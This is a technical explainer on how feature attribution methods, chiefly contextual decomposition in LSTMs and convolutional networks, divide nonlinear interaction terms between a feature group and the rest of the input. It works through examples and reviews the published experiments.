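# How attribution methods divide nonlinear interaction terms between a feature group and the rest of the input

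## Why a nonlinear function leaves a term that belongs to neither group

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, its attribution, that represents how much it contributed to the output. The features might be the words of a film review and the output a score for "positive", or they might be pixels and the output a score for "cat". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping that takes a model and an input with d features and returns d numbers. Dozens of methods fit this loose definition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main families and concludes that all of them make assumptions.

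A single feature is often too small a unit to score. In the phrase "not very good", the words "very good" are positive on their own, but "not" makes the whole phrase negative. Some methods therefore score a group of features together and treat the remaining features as the group's complement. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced one such method, contextual decomposition, for LSTMs, which are networks that process text one word at a time. The method splits every intermediate value, or activation, from input to output into a group part β and a remaining part γ. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, require that β + γ equal the activation at every layer, so the final β and γ add up to the network's output. The final β is the group's score.

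Some layers of a network have outputs that are easy to divide between β, the contribution of the feature group, and γ, the contribution of the rest of the input. Other layers produce a term that depends on both β and γ, so the method needs a rule for dividing it.

### Which layers split and which do not

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes a single neuron as σ(w·x + b). The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b, the bias, which comes from no input feature. It then passes the total through an activation function σ. Three of these functions matter most here:

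- ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.
- sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at z = 0.
- tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at z = 0.

The weighted sum splits exactly. If W is the layer's matrix of weights, then

W(β + γ) + b = Wβ + Wγ + b.

Wβ depends only on the group and Wγ only on the complement, but the bias depends on neither. A method can divide the bias between the two parts, as Singh and colleagues do, or keep it as a separate starting value and add both parts to it.

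The activation function's output cannot be split into one term for each part of its input. With tanh, β = 1 and γ = 1, each part alone gives tanh(1) ≈ 0.762, so two separate contributions would total 1.523. The actual output is tanh(2) ≈ 0.964, because the curve flattens as its input grows. No other pair of separate functions would add up to the output for every input either. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, point out that even ReLU(x₁ + x₂) cannot equal any function of x₁ plus any function of x₂.

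Nonlinearity prevents a clean split between the feature group and the rest of the input, but removing it is no solution because a deep network needs it to represent anything complicated. The textbook explains that an activation function must not be affine (a straight line), since a stack of affine layers is itself one affine function.

### The joint term

We can measure how far a function is from splitting by evaluating it four times: with neither part, with the group part alone, with the remaining part alone, and with both. For an activation function with no bias, these values are σ(0), σ(β), σ(γ) and σ(β + γ).

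Adding the group part alone changes the output by σ(β) − σ(0). Adding the remaining part alone changes it by σ(γ) − σ(0). If the two effects were independent, the output with both parts would be σ(0) plus these two changes, which is σ(β) + σ(γ) − σ(0). Subtracting that from the real output gives the joint term:

J = σ(β + γ) − σ(β) − σ(γ) + σ(0).

If a bias or some other value s is already in the sum, the four evaluations start from s instead of 0:

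J = σ(s + β + γ) − σ(s + β) − σ(s + γ) + σ(s).

Tsang and colleagues interpret J geometrically. The four evaluations are heights above the corners of a rectangle, and J is zero exactly when a plane passes through all four points. If the function is a sum of the form f₁(β) + f₂(γ), each term in the four-way difference appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so J is zero. A nonzero J therefore proves that the function cannot be written as such a sum.

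One might suspect that this is only one of many ways to measure the joint effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that it is the only one under four fairly modest conditions:

- All effects, separate and joint, add up to the total change in output.
- A feature that never affects the output takes part in no joint effect.
- Adding a function that has no joint effect for some set of features leaves that set's joint effect unchanged.
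- A set has no joint effect if the output stays constant whenever all features outside the set are absent.

So there is little to argue about in the size of J. The argument is over who gets it.

The joint term depends on the baseline, the reference input or activation that represents a feature's absence, which is often zero. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the whole output of 1 is joint, and two standard methods both assign ½ to each feature. With baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so only the second changes. It is assigned the full 1, and the joint term is zero. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid answers to different questions about the same prediction.

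### When there is nothing to divide

With zero bias, ReLU often has no joint term at all. If β and γ are both positive, ReLU passes both through unchanged and the output is simply β + γ. If both are negative, every one of the four values is 0. Only parts with opposite signs cause trouble, and then

J = −min(|β|, |γ|).

In a zero-bias ReLU layer, the size of the leftover term at each neuron is the amount by which the contributions of the group and its complement cancel each other. An allocation rule therefore matters only at neurons where the two contributions have opposite signs.

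For tanh, the addition formula gives J = −tanh(β)·tanh(γ)·tanh(β + γ). This is zero only if one part is zero or the two cancel exactly, so nearly every tanh neuron has a nonzero joint term. How that term is assigned hardly matters when β = γ = 0.1, where it is about −0.002 against an output of 0.197, but it matters a great deal when β = γ = 1, where the term is −0.559 against an output of 0.964. The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh and behaves in the same way.

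### Why completeness does not settle the split

Most attribution methods aim for completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. Completeness is also called efficiency, local accuracy or conservation, depending on the literature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature has any effect, so each should score 0, but without a baseline the scores would have to sum to 5.

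Now apply completeness to one activation function. Write β′ and γ′ for the two parts after the function. The requirement is

β′ + γ′ = σ(β + γ) − σ(0).

This is one equation with two unknowns. Suppose a rule gives the group its separate effect plus some amount a, and gives the complement its separate effect plus some amount c. Completeness demands that a + c = J, and it demands nothing else. Calling the group's share of the joint term λ gives

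β′ = σ(β) − σ(0) + λJ

γ′ = σ(γ) − σ(0) + (1 − λ)J.

Whenever J is not zero, every complete split has this form, and any value of λ will do. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reach the same conclusion for joint effects among any number of features: completeness requires the shares of each joint effect to sum to 1 and leaves the shares themselves open. (For ReLU and tanh, σ(0) is 0, so β′ and γ′ add up to the activation itself. For the sigmoid, σ(0) is ½. That half comes from neither part, and a method has to put it somewhere, much as it does with a bias.)

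If J is zero, the formula leaves only the obvious split. Completeness alone would still allow a rule to move any amount from one side to the other, so a further principle is needed to prevent this. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) propose that the effect a variable has by itself should go entirely to that variable. They also rewrite fourteen attribution methods as weighted sums of independent effects and interaction effects, and find that the methods differ mainly in the weights.

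Their toy model scores a scene as a study room by the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. With all three objects present, the score is 5. If the group is just the book, it scores 3 alone, and the desk and lamp score 0 without it. The remaining 2 is the joint term. The book's attribution could reasonably be anything from 3 to 5, and the attributions will still sum to 5 as long as the desk and lamp get the rest.

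A method can avoid the choice by reporting J separately. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) does something similar for crosscoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of learned features. It writes a layer's output as a sum of typical contributions from single features plus an error term that contains their interactions, then tries to bound that error. But a method that gives only one score for the group and one for everything else cannot report J separately. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on contextual decomposition, lists the division of credit between the group and the interactions as a separate source of approximation error.

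### Two examples and a neuron with a bias

**Example A** is a ReLU with zero bias, a group part of 2 and a remaining part of −3. The output is ReLU(−1) = 0. The group alone gives 2 and the complement alone gives 0, so

J = 0 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −2.

Every complete split has β′ = 2 − 2λ and γ′ = −2 + 2λ, which sum to zero for any λ. One can argue for a group score of 2, because the group would have produced 2 if the complement had not cancelled it. One can also argue for 0, because this neuron passes nothing on to the next layer. Both scores fit a complete split, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

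**Example B** is a gated product. A gate is a value that multiplies another signal inside a network, and the signal it multiplies is the source. Let the gate be 0.3 + 0.4 and the source 1 − 0.5, where 0.3 and 1 come from the group and 0.4 and −0.5 from the complement. The output is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and multiplying out the brackets gives four products:

| | Source part from group (1) | Source part from complement (−0.5) |
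|---|---|---|
| **Gate part from group (0.3)** | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| **Gate part from complement (0.4)** | 0.40 | −0.20 |

With zero as the baseline for both factors, the group alone produces 0.30 and the complement alone produces −0.20. The other two products each combine the group with the complement, and their sum is the joint term, −0.15 + 0.40 = 0.25.

Unlike the joint term in example A, this one comes in two visible pieces, which a rule can treat differently. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) draws this distinction for whole layers: a layer that multiplies two weighted sums breaks up into pairwise interactions between features, while a standard layer with an activation function does not. If a rule credits each mixed product to the side that supplied the gate part, the group gets 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, so λ = −0.6. If it credits each to the side that supplied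 the source part, the group gets 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, so λ = 1.6. Both splits are complete, but λ falls outside the range from 0 to 1 in both because the two pieces have opposite signs.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Prox* that gated units have largely replaced plain ReLU and the smoother GELU in the feed-forward blocks of current language models. The most widely adopted version is SwiGLU, which appears in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. It computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one through a smooth activation function, and multiplies the results. Both factors depend on the whole input, so each usually contains something from both the group and the complement, as in example B.

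A neuron's inputs can also have a joint effect without having any separate effects. An example is a ReLU with bias −1 and two inputs of 1, one from the group and one from the complement. With neither input, the output is ReLU(−1) = 0, and with either one alone, it is ReLU(0) = 0. With both, it is ReLU(1) = 1, so the whole output is joint and J = 1. Deng and colleagues call this kind of effect an AND pattern, since it appears only when all its inputs are present.

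The joint term in this neuron depends on how a method assigns the bias. If the method assigns the −1 to the group before applying the ReLU, the group's part becomes 0 and the complement's becomes 1, so the joint term disappears and the complement gets the entire output. If it assigns half of the bias to each side, each part becomes ½, and there is again no joint term. Dividing the bias first therefore also divides what would otherwise be the joint term, perhaps without anyone noticing.

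### Four policies

There are four obvious ways to choose λ: give the whole joint term to the group, give it all to the complement, split it in half, or divide it in proportion to some measure. For the proportional split, the table uses the absolute sizes of the two separate effects. Each cell shows the group's score followed by the complement's.

| Policy | Example A (output 0) | Example B (output 0.35) | ReLU with bias −1 (output 1) |
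|---|---|---|---|
| All to the group (λ = 1) | 0, 0 | 0.55, −0.20 | 1, 0 |
| All to the complement (λ = 0) | 2, −2 | 0.30, 0.05 | 0, 1 |
| Halves (λ = ½) | 1, −1 | 0.425, −0.075 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| In proportion to separate effects | 0, 0 | 0.45, −0.10 | undefined |

Each pair of numbers adds up to the output above it. In example B, the complement's score is slightly positive if the complement takes the whole joint term and negative under the other three policies.

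Proportional division can follow either the separate effects or the incoming parts, and the results can differ. In example A the separate effects are 2 and 0, so dividing in proportion to them gives the group the entire joint term and leaves it with 0. Dividing in proportion to the incoming parts, 2 and 3, sets λ to 0.4 and leaves the group with 1.2. For the ReLU with bias −1, both separate effects are 0, so their ratio is undefined, but the incoming parts are equal and would give each side half of the joint term.

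## Contextual decomposition in LSTMs: half shares at activations, nothing for the group at gates

Contextual decomposition, which James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu proposed in *Beyond Word Importance*, uses two of these four policies. At an activation function, it splits the joint term equally between the group and its complement. When an input or forget gate multiplies another signal, the method gives the whole joint term to the complement.

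LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) were a standard tool for language tasks at the time. Transformers have since become the dominant architecture, and *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (2024) extends the method to them.

### How an LSTM reads a text

An LSTM receives each word as a list of numbers, x. It also carries two lists, both initially zero, from one word to the next. The cell state c acts as the network's memory. The network computes the hidden state h from c and uses it to process the next word.

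At each word, the network computes four quantities from the current x and the previous h. They all have the form activation(Wx + Vh + b), but each has its own weights W and V and its own bias b:

- the forget gate f, a sigmoid, which sets how much of the old cell state to keep
- the input gate i, a sigmoid, which sets how much new content to add
- the candidate g, a tanh, which is the new content
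- the output gate o, a sigmoid, which sets how much of the cell state reaches h

The two states then change as follows, with lists multiplied entry by entry:

new c = f × old c + i × g

new h = o × tanh(new c)

Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, explains the first equation as forgetting followed by updating. Because f lies between 0 and 1, multiplying by it shrinks the entries of the old cell state, and i × g adds what the network takes from the current word. After the last word, the network multiplies h by output weights to get a score for each class, such as "positive" and "negative". The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

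### Carrying two parts through the network

To use contextual decomposition, one picks a phrase as the group. The method then repeats the LSTM's computation with h and c each split into β and γ. Murdoch, Liu and Yu want β to hold only what comes solely from the group, and γ to hold everything that involves the complement at least in part. Each word takes five steps:

1. Split the inputs to each gate and to the candidate. Vh becomes Vβ + Vγ. Wx is a group input if the current word is in the phrase and a complement input if it is not. The bias stays separate.
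2. Write each activation as a sum of contributions, one for each input.
3. Multiply out f × old c and i × g.
4. Sort the resulting products between the group and the complement. The two totals are the two parts of the new c.
5. Divide tanh(new c) between the two parts, and multiply both by o.

After the last word, multiplying β by the output weights gives the group's score for each class. The three authors interpret this score like a coefficient in logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up one weight per word.

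Steps 2 and 5 need an allocation rule for activations. Step 4 needs one for products.

### Activations: an average over orders

One way to divide tanh(y₁ + y₂) is to add the inputs one at a time and credit each with the change it causes. Murdoch and Arthur Szlam used this idea in an earlier method in 2017. Its inputs were words, which come in a natural order, and each word's contribution was the change in tanh(c) when the network read it. The changes form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate values cancel and only the final tanh(c) remains.

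The drawback is that the attributions depend on the order of the inputs, because the last one gets all of the joint term J. If two inputs of 1 enter a tanh, the first gets tanh(1) ≈ 0.762 and the second gets only the remaining 0.202.

Inside an LSTM gate, the inputs are the current word, the two parts of the previous hidden state and the bias, and these have no natural order. Contextual decomposition therefore averages over all the orders. With two inputs, the contribution of y₁ is

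½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)].

The first bracket is the separate effect of y₁. The second is the same effect plus J, so the average is that effect plus J/2, which corresponds to λ = ½. *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition* (Zhang and Nie, 2020) identifies this average as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

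In example A, a ReLU receives 2 from the group and −3 from the complement. Adding the group first gives contributions of 2 for the group and −2 for the complement. Adding the complement first gives 0 for both. The averages are 1 for the group and −1 for the complement.

The group would produce a score of 2 by itself, not 1. β includes half of the joint term, which depends on γ, so it is not quite "solely from the group" as the method intends. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* points out that changing words outside the group can change the group's score.

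The half share is exact only when there are two inputs. In the published equations, the current word and the previous group part enter a gate as separate inputs even if both belong to the group. For example, suppose a tanh has three inputs of 1, two from the group and one from the complement. Averaging over the orders of all three gives each a third of the output, so the group gets 0.663. Adding the two group inputs first and then averaging over two orders gives the group 0.599. The contributions sum to the full output in both versions, but the group's share of the negative joint term is 41% in the first and 50% in the second.

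### Gates: every mixed product goes to the complement

After step 2, a gate is a sum of contributions from the group, the complement and the bias, and so is the candidate g. Multiplying them gives nine kinds of product, which the method sorts like this:

| | Candidate: group | Candidate: complement | Candidate: bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input gate: group** | group | complement | group |
| **Input gate: complement** | complement | complement | complement |
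| **Input gate: bias** | group | complement | complement |

Any product with a factor from the complement goes to the complement. This is the policy λ = 0, which in example B gives the group 0.30 and the complement 0.05.

Most of the products in an LSTM involve both the group and the other words. Zhang and Nie removed the biases, multiplied out the whole network symbolically, and counted the distinct terms in its hidden state. There was 1 term after the first word, 12 after the second and 3,211 after the third. If the group is the first of the three words, 16 of the 3,211 terms involve only the group, 12 involve only the other words, and the remaining 3,183 involve both. The count doesn't measure how large the terms are, and contextual decomposition never lists them, because it keeps only two running totals. But its sorting rule determines how nearly all of them are divided between those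 totals.

The same rule applies to the forget gate, where it can shrink a phrase's score even when the LSTM retains most of the phrase's content. Suppose that at every word after the phrase the forget gate is 0.9, with 0.5 coming from the bias and 0.4 from the complement. The LSTM keeps 90% of the phrase's content at each word, but β keeps only 50%, because the 40% that depends on the complement moves to γ. After three words, the LSTM still holds 73% of the original content, with 12.5% in β and about 60% in γ.

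If the later words instead push the gate toward closing, lowering it to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, β still keeps 50%, and the complement gets a negative contribution for the reduction. A positive phrase can therefore keep a positive score even when later words cancel it.

### The bias and the output gate

Murdoch, Liu and Yu found that results improved when they always put the bias first in the orders, though they give no figures. Every other contribution then starts from b instead of 0, so the starting value s in the general formula for J is b.

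This choice changes the contributions for the ReLU with bias −1 and two inputs of 1. If the bias always comes first, it contributes ReLU(−1) − ReLU(0) = 0, and each input gets ½. Averaging over all six orders of the three terms gives each input 5/6 and the bias −2/3. Both sets of contributions sum to the output, 1.

At a sigmoid gate, the method also has to assign the ½ that comes from sigmoid(0). The published formula does not assign it, so the averaged contributions add up to the gate's value minus ½.

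The 2020 repository *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models*, from INK Lab at the University of Southern California, includes an adapted copy of the contextual decomposition code under Murdoch's 2018 copyright notice. In that code, the bias's share of a gate is sigmoid(b), not sigmoid(b) − ½, so the half goes to the bias. A gate that receives no input at all is therefore half open, and any group content that passes through it for that reason counts toward the group's share.

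This code departs from the published equations in two other ways. It adds the group's inputs together before averaging, so the group's share of the joint term is always exactly half. It also gives the product of the two biases to the group whenever the current word is inside the phrase, whereas the equations always give it to the complement. With an input-gate bias of 0 and a candidate bias of 0.2, the product is ½ × tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.099. The LSTM would add this amount even if the words were blank, but the code credits it to a five-word phrase five times, less whatever the forget gate removes.

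It is unclear whether either difference affected the published results. Murdoch notes that the original experiments ran in Torch, an older programming framework, and that the public code is a later translation.

Unlike the other two gates, the output gate is left whole, and the method multiplies both parts of tanh(c) by it. Murdoch, Liu and Yu report that dividing it in the same way as the forget gate did not improve results. The adapted code still has the divided version, commented out. Keeping the gate whole creates a third allocation rule, in which each mixed product goes to whichever side supplied the source. With the numbers in example B, the group would get 0.70 at an output gate, against 0.30 at an input gate.

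We can follow all three rules through a single word. Suppose example B is the product i × g, the old cell state is zero, and the output gate is 0.8. The second row differs only in its input-gate rule, which assigns each mixed product to the side that supplied the source part.

| Rule at the input gate | Cell state: group, complement | After tanh | After the output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed products to the complement | 0.30, 0.05 | 0.289, 0.048 | 0.231, 0.038 |
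| Mixed products to the source's side | 0.70, −0.35 | 0.639, −0.302 | 0.511, −0.242 |

Both rows add up to the same hidden state, 0.269, but the group's share more than doubles. The rule at the tanh has little effect in the first row, where the joint term is only −0.005. With these numbers, at least, the group's score depends far more on how the method sorts the products at the gate than on how it averages at the activation.

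### What the experiments tested

Murdoch, Liu and Yu tested the method on sentiment analysis with two sets of reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains film reviews of 2 to 52 words, with a sentiment label for every phrase. Their LSTM classified 87.2% of these reviews correctly. On a large set of Yelp reviews, their LSTM had an error rate of 4.6%. They computed scores for a random subset of the Yelp reviews that had at most 40 words.

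They compared contextual decomposition with four other methods:

- Gradient times input multiplies each word's numbers by the output's sensitivity to them.
- Integrated gradients adds up such sensitivities along a path from a baseline to the real input. The baseline here was a sequence of periods.
- Leave-one-out replaces a word with zeros and records the change in the output.
- Cell decomposition is the later form of the 2017 telescoping method. It also accounts for how much of each word's update the forget gates preserve.

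Logistic regression gives each word one easily interpreted coefficient, so the first test measured how closely each method's word scores correlated with those coefficients. Another test used longer phrases and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the scores separated positive phrases from negative ones.

| Method | Correlation, film reviews | Correlation, Yelp | Separation of long phrases, film reviews |
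|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

For single words, contextual decomposition agreed with a logistic regression slightly better than integrated gradients did on the film reviews, and slightly worse than cell decomposition did on Yelp. These results are little evidence of how the methods handle joint terms, because a logistic regression on single words has no interactions. Agreement with it shows only that a method recovers a word's typical effect.

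The phrase tests are more relevant to how the methods divide interactions. In "used to be my favorite", "favorite" is strongly positive, with a logistic regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile, but the whole phrase is negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other four methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch, Liu and Yu then searched the Yelp reviews for other phrases of up to five words that contained a part with the opposite sentiment. Contextual decomposition clearly separated the scores of the positive parts from those of the negative parts, while the other methods gave them nearly identical distributions.

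The long-phrase test repeated this with phrases that made up between one third and two thirds of a film review and had the opposite label from the review. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, well ahead of the other methods. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, and cell decomposition tended to score the negative phrases higher than the positive ones.

These tests assume that "favorite" should keep its own sentiment when other words reverse it. Someone who wants to know how much "favorite" raised the score of this review could reasonably accept an attribution near zero, or even a negative one. The tests' assumption favors methods that assign the context's effects to the complement, as contextual decomposition does at its input and forget gates.

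Leave-one-out does the opposite and gives the group the whole joint term (λ = 1), because removing a group also removes every joint effect it takes part in. In example B, the group would score 0.55. Leave-one-out's result on long phrases is lower, 0.58 against 0.74, but this is only weak evidence that the allocation rule matters, because the method also reruns the network on an altered input and measures changes in log probability. Cell decomposition also differs in several ways: it leaves all the gates whole, credits each word's update to that word, and gives the joint term at the tanh to the later word.

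Murdoch, Liu and Yu never changed the rule for mixed products while keeping the rest of the method fixed. The only internal changes they mention are to the position of the bias and the division of the output gate, and they give no numbers for either. Their results support the method as a whole but don't show how much each choice contributes to the improvement.

Their negation test depends more directly on the rule at the gates. They searched the film reviews for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", then computed an interaction score for each by subtracting the scores of the negation word and the part it negates from the score of the whole phrase. Contextual decomposition clearly separated the negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative. With leave-one-out, the only other method in the comparison that could produce such scores, the two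 groups overlapped noticeably around zero. The paper shows these results as plotted distributions and gives no summary statistic.

Example B shows why the subtraction works. If its two sides are "not" and "good", the words get the full 0.35 when scored together, because neither is in the complement, and 0.30 and −0.20 when scored separately. Subtracting the separate scores from 0.35 leaves 0.25, which is exactly the joint term. If the method also halved the joint term at gates, the separate scores would be 0.425 and −0.075, which add up to 0.35, so the interaction score would be zero. The same cancellation happens at a single tanh, where the method does use halves, so the interactions it detects must originate in the gate products.

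*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* turns this subtraction into a general measure of how much two words depend on each other. It subtracts the two words' separate β vectors from their joint β vector and divides the size of the remainder by the size of the joint vector. In English sentences, the measure generally fell as the grammatical distance between the words grew, even among pairs the same number of words apart. This would be expected if the mixed products reflect how the LSTM combines words, but the study did not test the measure with a different allocation rule.

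## Contextual decomposition in image networks: scoring the group as if it were alone

Convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers in 2018, consist mostly of weighted sums over small patches, ReLUs, and max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. They have no LSTM-style gates. In *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) extended contextual decomposition to these layers. They first tried the half-share rule from LSTMs, but it did not work well on deep networks trained on photographs. They replaced it with a rule that gives the group whatever its part would produce at a ReLU by itself and gives the complement the rest of the output.

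### The rule for each layer

At a ReLU, the two parts become

β′ = ReLU(β)

γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β).

This is the policy λ = 0, which gives the whole joint term to the complement. In example A, where the group part is 2 and the remaining part is −3, the scores are 2 and −2. The neuron outputs 0, but the method still passes 2 and −2 to the next layer. They cancel in the next weighted sum but may not cancel in the group's final score, because the next ReLU rule depends only on β, which now includes a contribution from the inactive neuron.

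The rule also means that β is never negative just after a ReLU. If the group part is −3 and the remaining part is 5, the output is 2, and the scores are 0 for the group and 2 for the complement. Without the group, the output would have been 5, so the group scores 0 even though it lowered the output by 3. A group can end up with a negative score only if a later layer multiplies its positive part by a negative weight.

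Before each ReLU comes a weighted sum with a bias, which the method divides in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two contributions:

β′ = Wβ + b·|Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b·|Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|).

If Wβ = 2, Wγ = −3 and b = 1, the group gets two fifths of the bias and the complement three fifths, so the parts are 2.4 and −2.4. They sum to 0, and the ReLU rule leaves both unchanged.

The group's share of the bias depends on the size of the complement's contribution. If Wγ were −18, the group would get a tenth of the bias and its part would be 2.1. If Wγ were 0, the group would get all of the bias and its part would be 3.

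Max-pooling needs a different kind of rule. Suppose it compares two positions:

| | Group part | Remaining part | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position 1** | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| **Position 2** | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The method finds the position with the largest full activation, which is position 2 with a value of 3, and passes on the β and γ at that position, 0.5 and 2.5. Taking the largest β and the largest γ separately would give 4 and 2.5, which sum to 6.5 instead of the 3 that the network keeps.

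Alone, the group's highest score would be 4, at position 1, and the complement's would be 2.5, at position 2. The complement is assigned exactly 2.5, so the group receives the entire joint term of −3.5 in this example, the reverse of what happens at a ReLU.

### How close this comes to running the group alone

In a network with no biases and no max-pooling, β at the input is the group's features with zeros everywhere else. Each layer multiplies β by the weights and applies ReLU, as the network would if given that input. The group's score is therefore the network's output when everything outside the group is zero.

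Singh and colleagues call this simpler procedure build-up. Tsang and colleagues use a general form of it, called ArchAttribute, which gives a group the score

φ(group) = f(group present, everything else at baseline) − f(everything at baseline).

For the photo classifier VGG-16, Singh and colleagues plotted the group's part, β, at successive layers beside the activations from build-up. The two looked similar in early layers and differed visibly in later ones. The ReLU rule treats β just as the network would, so the difference must come from the biases, the max-pooling, or both.

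The bias rule can make a group's contextual decomposition score differ from its build-up score, as in the ReLU with bias −1 and two inputs of 1. Build-up gives a group of one input ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, because one input is not enough to activate the neuron. Contextual decomposition assigns the group only half of the bias, so the group gets ReLU(1 − ½) = ½. The other half of the bias goes to the complement, which is absent from the build-up calculation.

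### Separate scores need not add up

In example A, the group with part 2 scores 2 and its complement scores −2. If the −3 is the group in a second call, it scores ReLU(−3) = 0 and its complement scores 0 − 0 = 0.

| Rule | Score when the 2 is the group | Score when the −3 is the group | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(β) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half shares | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Each call is complete, because its β′ and γ′ sum to the output. But when each of the two features is scored as the group in its own call, the two scores sum to 2, while the output is 0. Each call assigns the joint term of −2 to the complement, so neither group score includes it. Scoring every patch of an image separately and adding up the results therefore generally won't recover the output.

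Tsang and colleagues count this against contextual decomposition, which fails their version of completeness for separately scored groups. ArchAttribute would have the same problem in example A, where it also gives 2 and 0. To avoid it, they find sets of features that interact, merge any sets that overlap, and score only the merged sets. The two inputs in example A interact, so they become a single group with a score of 0. If no interaction crosses between groups, no joint term is left over and the scores add up.

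Singh and colleagues instead use the gap as information. Their full method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), starts from single features and repeatedly enlarges groups by adding neighbours, preferring those that raise the group's score most. This produces a tree of phrases or image patches, each with its own score. At a single ReLU, the score of the combined group minus the two separate scores is exactly J. If each separate score included half of J, this difference would be zero, as it was at a single tanh.

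### Why half shares gave way

Another team, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), independently developed the half-share version for convolutional networks and published it in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*. They wanted to know which letters a network uses to predict grammatical features such as gender and number. They split each weighted sum into a group part, a remaining part and the bias, averaged each part's effect on the ReLU output over all six orders in which the three can be added, and then added the bias's contribution to γ. Their max-pooling rule is the one described above.

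If the group's part is 2, the complement's part is −3, and the bias is 1, the older version assigns 1 to the group and −1 to the complement, while the newer rules assign 2.4 and −2.4.

They tested the method by adding an artificial character to the start of Spanish words. In some runs they added it only to words of one class, so that it fully revealed the class. The network then classified every test word of that class correctly, and the method ranked the artificial character highest every time. As they made the character less reliable, its attribution fell and the real suffix's rose. When the character carried no information, the attributions moved to other characters.

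Their study of *gusta* ("likes") is closer to a test of interactions. Many feminine Spanish words end in -a, but this verb form has no gender, and the network correctly predicted none. The method assigned a positive score for "feminine" to the final -a and a negative one to the stem *gust*. Among words that end in -a but are not feminine, the strongest positive scores did not differ between the 44 the network got wrong and the 199 it got right. The strongest negative scores differed somewhat (p = 0.070), which is weak support for their view that the network relies on counterevidence to reject the feminine label.

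These results come from a network with one convolutional layer, one ReLU and one max-pooling step before the final classifier. The same approach had problems on VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights.

Singh and colleagues used heat maps of the scores for several photographs to compare four versions of the method on VGG-16: the original, one with only the new bias rule, one with only the new ReLU rule, and one with both. Dividing the bias made the maps look less noisy. Changing the ReLU rule removed extremely large scores from regions they judged should not have influenced the prediction. With both changes, the scores had reasonable sizes and the maps looked sensible. The changes made little difference on their smaller models for handwritten digits and film reviews.

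It isn't obvious why half shares lead to extreme values. Neither ReLU rule can increase the magnitude of the group's part, and in the example with parts of 2 and −3, the older version gives the smaller scores. The large values must therefore build up over many layers. One plausible reason is that the new β is computed almost as if the network were run on the group alone, which keeps it in an ordinary range. Under half shares, β takes a series of values that no input would produce, and a large positive β and a large negative γ can grow together while their sum stays modest. Singh and colleagues do not test this explanation or offer another.

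Their evidence is also purely visual, and they don't measure how well each heat map reflects the network's behaviour. The change did remove the extreme scores, which are a good reason to distrust a method. But a heat map that highlights the crane in a photograph of a crane matches what a person expects, and the network may have used something else.

Neither of the paper's two quantitative tests compares the new ReLU rule with half shares inside an otherwise identical method. In one, eleven graduate students used ACD and three other methods to judge models, but ACD's tree of groups could account for any advantage over methods that give flat scores. The other measured how much small adversarial changes to an image disturb the tree, and compared ACD with occlusion, another name for leave-one-out.

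Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, later used contextual decomposition scores during training. Their skin-cancer data contained coloured patches in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones, so a network could learn to treat a patch as evidence that an image was benign. They penalised VGG-16 for assigning importance to the patches. On test images without patches, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.59.

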